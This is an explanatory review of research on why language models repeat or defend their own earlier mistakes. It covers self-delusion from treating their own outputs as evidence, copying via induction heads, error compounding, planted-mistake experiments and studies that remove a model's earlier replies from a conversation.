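The mismatch explains errors in general better than it explains agreement with earlier errors. A model continuing unfamiliar text should do worse at everything, but it's not obvious why it would defend the mistake that made the text unfamiliar. The fine-tuning data may be the reason, since it contains few examples of an assistant correcting itself.

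### Mistaking its own choices for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, describes a problem that would remain even if a model predicted its training data perfectly. In its main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on many such games, but the training data leave out what the expert was told. The model correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that whoever opens a box gets the prize.

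Now the model plays. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. In every game it has seen, a player who chose box 1 got the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. In symbols, with A for the chosen box:

P(prize | A = 1) = 1

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = ½

The "do" marks a value that somebody set from outside, without the knowledge that would normally inform it. A wet street is evidence of rain, unless someone has just hosed it down. Similarly, the expert's choice is evidence about the boxes, but the model's random choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own choice as evidence. A model can avoid this by learning only from the results of its actions, not from the fact that it took them.

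Their second example shows how the confusion leads to repetition. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator tries machine 3 first and loses. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 7.7%. But an imitator that also counts its own choice as evidence raises it to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, and this outweighs the loss. In one of three simulated runs, such an imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled mostly on machine 2. All three imitators that did not count their own choices as evidence ended up mostly playing machine 1.

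With language models, the hidden information is whatever the writers of the training text knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason to, so the name in the context becomes evidence for Maxwell, and the model may stick to its guess more firmly. GPT-4's answer about the senator fits this pattern. A person who begins with "yes" generally has a senator in mind, but GPT-4 wrote "yes" before finding one.

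Ortega and colleagues express the remedy as a change to the formula for inferring the hidden information θ. Suppose the user wrote the first and third words of a text and the model wrote the second. Ordinary prediction multiplies the probabilities of all three words given θ. The corrected version leaves out the factor for the model's own word, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), but still uses that word to calculate the probability of the user's reply.

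This matters most when the rest of the context gives little information about θ. If the paper's title page is in the prompt, a wrong guess about its author should do little harm. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not remove the problem. Exposure bias is different, because a perfect predictor would not have it.

Training a model on its own actions and their consequences can reduce its tendency to treat its guesses as correct. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has a code of 15 binary switches. Ten switches had the same setting in every game, the other five varied, and the experts in the training data always knew the code. A small model trained on the experts' games learned the fixed part, guessed the rest, and predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures labelled. The gap between its predictions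 and the true probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still hadn't learned the code, and it opened the lock about as often as before, in roughly 17% of games.

Chat models are also trained on their own outputs, so they should suffer less from this problem than pretrained ones. A model would have to recognise its own words before it could discount them, and there is evidence that some models can recognise them. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a chat model assigned a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and a probability near zero to having written texts by people. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that five large chat models were all more certain about the next token when reading their own answers than when reading those of other models, whereas the pretrained version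 of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference.

A model's ability to recognise its own text does not show that it discounts its earlier claims. The model is more certain after its own text, when a cautious reader would, if anything, hope for less certainty. However, this is certainty about the next word, which can be high because the model has settled on a phrasing, so it is a poor guide to how the model weighs evidence.

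### Copying from the context

Transformers also have a mechanism that repeats text without inferring anything about authors or hidden facts. Their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that adds information about the preceding token to each token. If "91 is prime" is already in the context and the model has just written "91 is" again, an induction head raises the probability of "prime".

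Researchers have switched these heads off in small models and confirmed that they contribute to learning from the context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still follows the principle of matching repeated sequences. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes other heads that counteract copying, called "copy suppression" heads, in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. When that model is about to repeat a word from the context with high confidence, these heads make the word less likely.

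Simple copying doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or who wrote it. It could explain why a coding assistant repeatedly proposes the same failed fix, but not why GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, because those factors appeared nowhere in the context.

### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has drawn a much more sweeping conclusion from the fact that models build on their own output. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, calls such models "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

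P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. An answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 times. LeCun wrote that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he said so again at New York University in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts in a reply. What needs testing is whether errors are independent and whether a single one ruins an answer for good. LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

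Snowballing is a reason to doubt that errors are independent. For the same average error rate, clustering means that flawed answers contain more errors but more answers have none. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, the average error rate is 5.8%. If errors were independent, 55% of texts with ten statements would be free of errors. The actual figure is 74%, because the careless authors make most of the errors. For texts with 100 statements, it is 12% instead of 0.3%. The probability of an error-free text still falls towards zero in this example as texts get longer, but more slowly.

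Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical turning points, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Concentrating errors on these key tokens does not by itself make a fully correct text more likely. If an average of one error per 100 tokens falls entirely on nine key tokens, each is wrong 11% of the time, and the probability that all nine are right is 35%, slightly below LeCun's 37%. Their argument works only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, so that a text ten times as long has far fewer than ten times as many key tokens. They suggest that it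 does, but a fixed share of 9% would mean that k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has yet fitted their formula to data.

The stronger reply is that models can repair errors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons in writing can write a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with a correct answer. Suppose that at each step a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e and a wrong one is corrected with probability r. As the text gets longer, the share of steps at which the reasoning is correct approaches r / (e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is about 91%.

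Consistency pressure matters in this model because it lowers r, the chance of repair. If r falls from 10% to 1%, the share drops from 91% to 50%, even though the language model makes new errors no more often. Experiments by Liao and colleagues suggest that r varies greatly with the kind of error. Reasoning models lost far more accuracy when the planted text was close to a finished solution than when it was a faulty first step.

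### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in which errors should follow an earlier one and in what should prevent them.

| Explanation | Errors that should follow | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the author | Errors on any subject, rising steeply after several mistakes, and claims that fit the author's apparent beliefs | Signs that a careful author is writing |
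| Exposure bias | Errors of any kind after text unlike the training data, with no tendency to agree with the first | Better prediction, or practice with the model's own output |
| Own choices as evidence | False support for a guess, mainly where the model lacks the answer | Relevant facts in the context, or training on the results of its own choices |
| Copying | The same words again, whether true or false | Rewording the earlier statement |

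GPT-4's false factors are the kind of support that someone with good grounds for answering "no" would give, which fits the idea that it treated its own answer as evidence. But it might have given much the same factors if it were inferring the beliefs of a mistaken author, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right. When Zhao and colleagues altered biographies to give a false date of birth in the first sentence, the rest of GPT-4o's text was no less accurate. This counts against a strong "careless author" effect from a single error, but doesn't rule out an effect after several.

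The running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues comes closer to isolating that effect. The prompt includes a dictionary that supplies every number, so the model doesn't have to guess any facts. Each total is also new, so copying an old one rarely gives a correct or even plausible answer. If wrong totals in the history still lead to new addition errors, the likely causes are inference about a careless author and exposure bias. Comparing models of different sizes can help separate the two, since exposure bias should shrink as models get better at prediction.

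In such tests, a planted mistake may influence the model less than the same mistake would if the model had made it, particularly if its style is unlike the model's own. G. and Lindsey found that chat models are less certain of the next token after another model's text than after their own, and that they can often report that someone else wrote the start of their answer. Planting the model's own most common wrong answer, as Nam and colleagues did for open-ended problems, reduces the difference in influence but may not remove it.

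## What planted wrong answers do to the next answer

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in a conversation and measured how the model's next answer changed. They tested ten models on ten tasks, including science questions, programming and disputed policy claims. They use "pigeonholing" to mean any undesirable difference between the answers a model gives with and without the added context. The term is broader than consistency pressure, because the context can also be a user's wrong suggestion and the difference can be a loss of variety.

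In the assistant version of the spatial test, the user poses a problem and adds "Think critically". The planted reply is a wrong answer in bold type, with no working. This exchange appears twice, word for word, and then the user poses the same problem again. Other tests use between one and ten exchanges. The user version has no earlier exchange, and the user ends the question with "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

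### How far accuracy fell

The spatial test has 43 problems about common shapes. After two planted mistakes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 84.6% to 79.3%. On average, the three models lost 37% of their original accuracy, or 20 percentage points. After a user's suggestion, they lost an average of 39%, or 22 points, and Sonnet lost 16 points, compared with 5 after the planted mistakes.

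For the coding test, Nam and colleagues gave each model 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt. Accuracy fell by 36% on average after five planted mistakes and by 45% after a user's wrong suggestion. Choosing failed problems makes the test relevant to the frustrated programmer in the paper's opening, since it measures whether another try works better when the model can't see the failed code. The test does not show how often a planted bug would make a model fail a problem it normally solves.

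The format of the planted replies may also lower accuracy. Repeated exchanges resemble the examples people put in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. In the spatial test, the planted replies give only an answer, and a model that imitates them skips the working. A user's suggestion sets no such pattern, yet it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 28 points, compared with 29 for the planted replies, so format is unlikely to explain most of that model's loss. A direct test would be to plant correct answers to other problems, also without working, and check whether accuracy still falls.

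Planted answers also shifted the models' stated opinions. The models had to answer Y or N to 56 claims, including one that employers should be allowed to track their employees. Without added context, they departed from their own majority answer about 3% of the time. That rose to 28% after two planted assistant messages with the opposite answer, and to 18% when the user said they strongly believed the opposite answer. Sonnet, the steadiest model on the spatial problems, changed sides most often, at 40%. The assistant's stance appeared twice and the user's once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role label.

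### Repeating the mistake

Three small open models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions with up to five planted mistakes in the conversation history. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No mistake | 1 assistant mistake | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 user mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
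| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

Every extra mistake lowered the average, but the first lowered it most, accounting for 40% to 67% of the total drop. These figures fit better with models copying the earlier answer than with models mainly inferring that the author is careless. If they were mainly inferring carelessness, chat models should have changed little after one mistake and dropped steeply after several.

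The averages combine tests where accuracy barely fell with tests where it fell sharply. After five planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 95.2%. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, its score fell from 40.9% to 22.2% after one mistake and to 15.2% after five, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the other losses are hard to interpret. MotiveBench, a test about people's motives, counts a scenario as wrong if any of its three answers is wrong, which magnifies every drop. Gemma-2-2B scored only 13.6% on GPQA without any planted mistake, so the scoring program probably could not read many of its answers.

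The damage can't keep growing for ever, at least in theory. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, repeated an assertion up to 1,000 times within a single prompt. They prove that in an idealised transformer with unlimited context, the effect of repetition approaches a limit. The main reason is that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads:

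Σ eˢᵗ vₜ / Σ eˢᵗ

where vₜ is the information from token t and sₜ is the score that sets its weight. More copies of a sentence add to the top and the bottom of this fraction alike, so the average settles. What matters then is the final gap between the model's scores for the asserted answer and for its original one. If the asserted answer ends up ahead, enough repetition changes the model's choice, and if it ends up behind, no amount does.

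In tests on six open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the predictions did level off. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never. The prompts had no earlier turns, so the result applies to repeated assistant messages only by analogy, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate the decline in the table far beyond five mistakes.

### Choosing the planted option

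A planted wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy without the model adopting that answer, so Nam and colleagues counted how many of the wrong choices on GPQA matched the planted one. They had drawn it at random from the three wrong options, so a model that ignored it would match it in a third of its wrong answers, even if the model tended to pick some wrong options more than others.

Across seven open models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched the mistakes planted in the assistant's earlier messages when there were two, 65% to 94% when there were five and 75% to 99% when there were ten. If wrong answers not influenced by the context match a third of the time, a share of 45% means the model took about 18% of its wrong answers from the context, and 87% means about 80%. Gemma-2-2B matched a single suggestion from the user 35% of the time, which is close to chance, while Qwen2.5-3B matched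 it 89% of the time.

### Does knowing the answer protect a model?

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model can be led into errors even on problems it solves reliably, though they had expected hard problems to be the vulnerable ones. They compared each model's accuracy on each problem before and after planting mistakes, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the problems keep the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For the seven open models, it was between 0.23 and 0.47 after two mistakes and between −0.01 and 0.41 after ten.

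That conclusion is too general. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these two mostly kept their strengths and weaknesses. A low correlation is also only an indirect sign of vulnerability, because it shows that the ranking of the problems changed, not how many well-known answers the model lost. The results by test are mixed. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing on ARC, where it was nearly perfect, but lost more than half of its score on GPQA. Gemma-2-2B, however, started at 86% on ARC and fell to 67% after one mistake.

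### Full solutions and reasoning models

A wrong answer given without its reasoning leaves a model no steps to check. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models complete wrong solutions written by strong open models, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The solutions were in the user's message, so the study doesn't test how models treat their own earlier messages. The problems were ones that the open models solved only some of the time.

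Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell further, from 51% to 18% on average over four competitions. The strongest models lost little, with GPT-5 dropping about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. Each competition had only 10 to 21 problems, and the Gemini figures may contain an error, because the paper's table lists identical scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in one competition.

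Adding a second, different wrong draft lowered scores further on some tasks. Qwen3-32B scored 58% on the selected GPQA questions with no draft, 34% with one and 23% with two. On the mathematics problems, the second draft often made little difference.

Warning models that the draft was wrong helped some but not others. On the 2024 AIME problems, Nemotron-32B lost 7 points with the warning and 16 without it, whereas GPT-OSS-120B lost 41 with it and 22.5 without. A warning may fail partly because models borrow more than the final answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new solutions were closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were, even when the prompt warned that the draft was wrong.

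### Fewer different answers

Planted answers also make a model's replies more alike. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 50 GPQA questions and calculated the entropy, which is 2 bits if a model picks all four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Averaged over the seven open models, entropy fell from 0.89 bits to 0.47 after two planted wrong answers and to 0.10 after ten. It also fell to 0.10 after ten correct planted answers, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on whether the earlier answers are true.

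This does no harm with correct answers to a quiz, but it can in programming, because there are often several good solutions. For five problems, the researchers planted a solution with an unusual approach. One problem is whether a single swap can turn a given arrangement of the letters a, b and c into "abc", and the planted program lists the answer for all six arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used that approach unprompted, but did so in all 50 attempts after seeing it five times presented as its own work. Averaged over three models and five problems, 41% of programs followed the planted approach when it carried the assistant label and 55% when the user suggested it. The paper's text gives these figures as 20% and 28%, but those are average counts out of 50, not percentages.

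A model can reuse a planted answer's approach without repeating its errors. As printed in the paper, the planted program for the fifth problem calls a function that doesn't exist. Claude's sample output keeps the program's recursive method and much of its wording but corrects the function name.

In open-ended conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro originally gave an average of 49 different replies out of 50 to each question from PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts. When five copies of one of its own earlier replies were planted in the conversation, it gave about 8. Sonnet went from 42 to 18, and GPT-4.1 only from 48 to 46. These counts treat two replies as different if a single word differs, but Gemini's replies also became more similar in meaning, with their similarity score rising from 0.85 to 0.98.

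Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model less likely to repeat them. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) put the same question to eight models 30 times in one conversation, leaving each model's real answers in view. When asked for a random digit in separate sessions, GPT-4o said 7 about 70% of the time, but within one conversation it chose each of the ten digits almost equally often. On hard factual questions, it gave its favourite answer 39% of the time within one conversation, down from 68% in separate sessions.

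Vo and colleagues counted different answers along a single conversation, while Nam and colleagues counted them across many replies to the same history. A model that always says 3 after 7 would look varied by the first count and rigid by the second. The histories also differ, because a model that generates its own answers can move away from the first one, whereas five identical planted answers set a pattern of repetition. Someone who asks again for a random digit plainly wants a new draw, but the intent is less clear when the question has one right answer.

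### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues tried to make three small models resistant to mistakes by planting some in their training questions. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final answer. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, accuracy was 43% higher when the test history contained assistant mistakes and 60% higher when it contained a user mistake. Direct preference optimization, a second method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced gains of 34% and 35%, respectively.

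The gains were uneven. With three assistant mistakes in the history, Qwen3-4B rose from 47% to 65% on tests of social reasoning but stayed at 58–59% on tests of knowledge and logic. Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, both before and after the training, compared with 45.1% when there was no mistake. The 60% figure also partly reflects a poor baseline. On ARC with a user's mistake, ordinary reinforcement learning had cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 72% to 14%. Training with mistakes brought it to 92%, 77 points above that baseline but 20 above the untrained model.

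Some of the improvement may come from a shortcut: if the planted answer is always wrong, a model can learn to rule it out without solving the problem. After training, Gemma-2-2B scored 13.6% on GPQA without planted mistakes and 33.8% with them, almost exactly what it would get by guessing among the three remaining options. A model that relied on this shortcut would do badly when its earlier answer was right, but the planted answers in Nam and colleagues' tests of the trained models were all wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh when it judged a draft wrong and to reuse a draft it judged correct. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft, but it became notably worse at using correct drafts.

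The training also did little to help models recover from their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let each model attempt a question three times in a row, without feedback. After three attempts, models trained with planted mistakes scored at most 2 points more than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B scored 35% on GPQA after training with planted mistakes, against 27% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They explain that resisting a bad context only restores ability the model already has, and a model that has just failed a problem may lack the ability to solve it.

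Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained on successive attempts instead. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. When it failed a mathematics problem five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases, although the user had asked it to try again after each attempt. Reinforcement learning could explain this without any consistency pressure, because it tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer. A model that gave one answer 93% of the time in fresh contexts would also repeat it five times running in 70% of cases.

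In their own method, the model sees its real failed attempts, each followed by a request to try again. A correct answer on attempt t earns γᵗ, with γ below 1, so early success pays more. The program then subtracts

λ(1 − E/T)

where T is the number of attempts, E the number of different answers among them and λ the strength of the penalty. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ and five different ones cost nothing. This raised success over several attempts by up to 14% compared with ordinary training. Unlike the models in Nam and colleagues' test, these ones learned from failures of their own and from a user who signalled each failure.

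## What happens when a model's earlier messages are removed or replaced

Experiments with planted mistakes show that a wrong message can mislead a model. In ordinary use, though, a model's messages also contain correct steps, useful summaries and questions to the user. To measure the net effect of these messages, researchers take a finished conversation, remove or replace what the model wrote, and have the model answer the final message again. Several of these researchers use a test in which models do badly even without planted mistakes.

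### Instructions revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) takes instructions that models usually handle well and splits them into short messages. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes to get to 60. When this problem is split, the user's first message asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ends when the model being tested gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

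The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, which covered programming, database queries, calls to software functions, mathematics, table captions and document summaries. When an instruction was split across several messages, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they got it all at once. Rewording the instructions to split them explains little of this drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

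Results also varied much more from run to run. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

Laban and colleagues suspect that premature answers are one cause. On programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. An early attempt has to guess at missing details, and later attempts seem to build on it. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given in full. These are only correlations, and the problems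 that models answer early may differ from the others.

In another version of the test, the user ended the split conversation with a message that repeated all the pieces. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it saw only the list of pieces. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the last message contained everything it needed. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was 18 points. The earlier conversation included the user's messages as well as the model's, so the comparison doesn't show which of them lowered the scores.

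### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of splitting an instruction across several messages from the effect of the model's own earlier replies. The researchers ran split conversations on the same six kinds of task with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered Luna's score by 0.137, Qwen's by 0.224 and the other models' scores by amounts in between. The researchers then replaced every assistant message except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again.

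The edit raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041). Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by .186 on average, so the edit recovered about a seventh of the loss.

Replacing a message with the single word "Acknowledged" also shortens the context, which might help a model regardless of what the deleted text said. To test this, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original message. The gain over the unedited conversations was .069 with the single word and .068 with the longer filler. The shorter context alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although a long message made of one repeated word is unlike a normal reply. The gain was larger in this sample than in the full set, but its confidence interval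 was wide (.024 to .115 for the single word) and overlaps the interval for the full set.

### Why the average is small

A model's earlier messages matter more in single conversations than the average of .027 suggests. In the four of six tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The outcome changed in about a quarter of these conversations, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the success rate rose only from 69% to 75%.

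These rates also imply that deleting everything is a poor general policy. If they held for other models, deletion would do more harm than good for any model that failed in fewer than about 22% of its conversations.

Chance accounts for some of the changes. A model can give a different answer when it runs again on the same text, even at temperature 0, and any failure that comes out right by chance on the second run counts as a rescue. Rerunning the conversations with their history intact would show how many changes to expect without an edit.

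The effects also differed by task and model. Replacing the replies lowered programming scores by .133, perhaps because a draft program is a useful base for the next version. It raised function-call scores by .223. Those tasks require a complete set of calls, and a model that has already written some of them might give only the new ones. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149 without its earlier replies, while the other four models' scores rose by about .07 on average.

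*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a set of long Chinese conversations, tests more directly when a model's earlier replies help. Seventeen recent models answered the last message of each conversation with three different histories. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| What the last message requires | Model's own replies | Replies by GPT-5.5 | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a casual remark from early on | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
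| Using the latest version of details that kept changing | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back because the conditions for acting are unmet | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. The model must not suggest lilies, which are toxic to cats. Ye and colleagues found that good replies often turn such a remark into an explicit requirement, which is easier to find later. When budgets or schedules keep changing, however, the model's summaries preserve old values that conflict with the current ones. In those cases, removing the model's replies improved performance by 14 points.

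The averages again combine very different results. Without the models' earlier replies, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the memory tasks rose from 48.5 to 69.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 35.0 to 16.6. Each score comes from a single run judged by one model, so small differences are unreliable.

The quality of the replies matters too, as GPT-5.5's replies helped with both memory and changing details. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models by having one write the earlier replies and another write the last. In a test where each message adds instructions, such as required keywords, using another model's earlier replies changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. GPT-5-nano did better with any other model's replies than with its own. But the score also depends on how well the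 earlier replies followed the instructions, so it doesn't isolate their influence on the last reply.

Khraishi and colleagues also asked models questions about a passage that stayed in the context throughout. The effects were at most about 4 points, but they were statistically significant in 16 of 72 pairings, compared with about four expected by chance. The models relied to some extent on the earlier answers even when they had the passage.

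Removing their earlier replies can help weaker models a great deal on simple problems. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 split mathematics problems, with and without their own earlier replies. Without the replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems instead of 33, and Mistral-7B solved 17 instead of 3. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 instead of 41, a difference that could be due to chance. Şenol did not control for length, so the shorter context may have contributed to the improvement.

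Repeated mistakes explain only part of this. Every reply had to end with either a final answer or a note that the model needed more information. When Mistral-7B could see its own earlier replies, it tended to keep writing the note even after the user had supplied all the information, which looks more like copying a pattern than defending an error.

A model can also be trained to depend less on its earlier replies. *MAIGO* (2026) describes a training method that removes those replies, keeps the user's messages, and uses the model's response to this shortened conversation as a reference for how it should respond when the replies are present. The method substantially narrowed the performance gap between instructions split across several messages and instructions given all at once.

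### Editing one message at a time

Replacing all the replies together doesn't show which ones mattered, so Li and colleagues also edited single messages, a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one assistant message with "Acknowledged" and kept everything before it. Then they replayed the user's later messages, and the model wrote a new reply to each. They did this for every assistant message except the last in each of 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than it did on the same task with a full instruction.

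In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 76 of 157 failures (48.4%) could be turned into successes with a single edit. When each conversation is weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The last figure is probably too low for conversations in general, because the right-or-wrong conversations in this sample had all failed and their scores could not fall further.

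The 48.4% probably overstates how often a single message was decisive, because each conversation was rerun with about six different edits. If a rerun succeeded by luck 10% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

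A message's position had little bearing on how much replacing it helped. Edits to early messages helped slightly more than edits to later ones (a correlation of −.139), and the number of turns between the edit and the end of the conversation made almost no difference. Among the conversations that any edit improved, two-thirds had more than one message whose replacement helped, which is evidence against the idea that a single mistake usually ruins a conversation.

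Li and colleagues also looked for traces of these effects inside Qwen3-14B. They compared the model's internal state at the user's later messages with and without the edit. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed this state slightly more than edits that made no difference, but the gap was only about .003 on a scale where 0 means identical states. The gap reversed when they pooled all the tasks. How much the model attended to a message did not distinguish messages that mattered from those that didn't, and no other signal did so across all three tasks they examined.

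### Real conversations

Split instructions are artificial because every message belongs to the same task, whereas people often change the subject. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, taken from two public collections of chat logs. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered each user message after the first with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 90%.

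The table shows for how many of the four models each reduced version did about as well as the full history.

| What the model sees besides the current message | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the previous exchange | 4 | 3 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

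The standard for "about as well" was generous, allowing a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals of the two win rates. Even so, one-sentence summaries often beat the full history, and they shortened the typical answer by about a quarter. When the models could see their complete earlier replies, they tended to repeat old material.

So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. The earlier replies mattered more for follow-ups, where answers written without those replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

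The replies in these logs came mostly from other, often stronger models. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with those replies removed, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers with the full history. The DeepSeek result is fragile, because the model did slightly better with the full history when the judge read the final answers without the reasoning.

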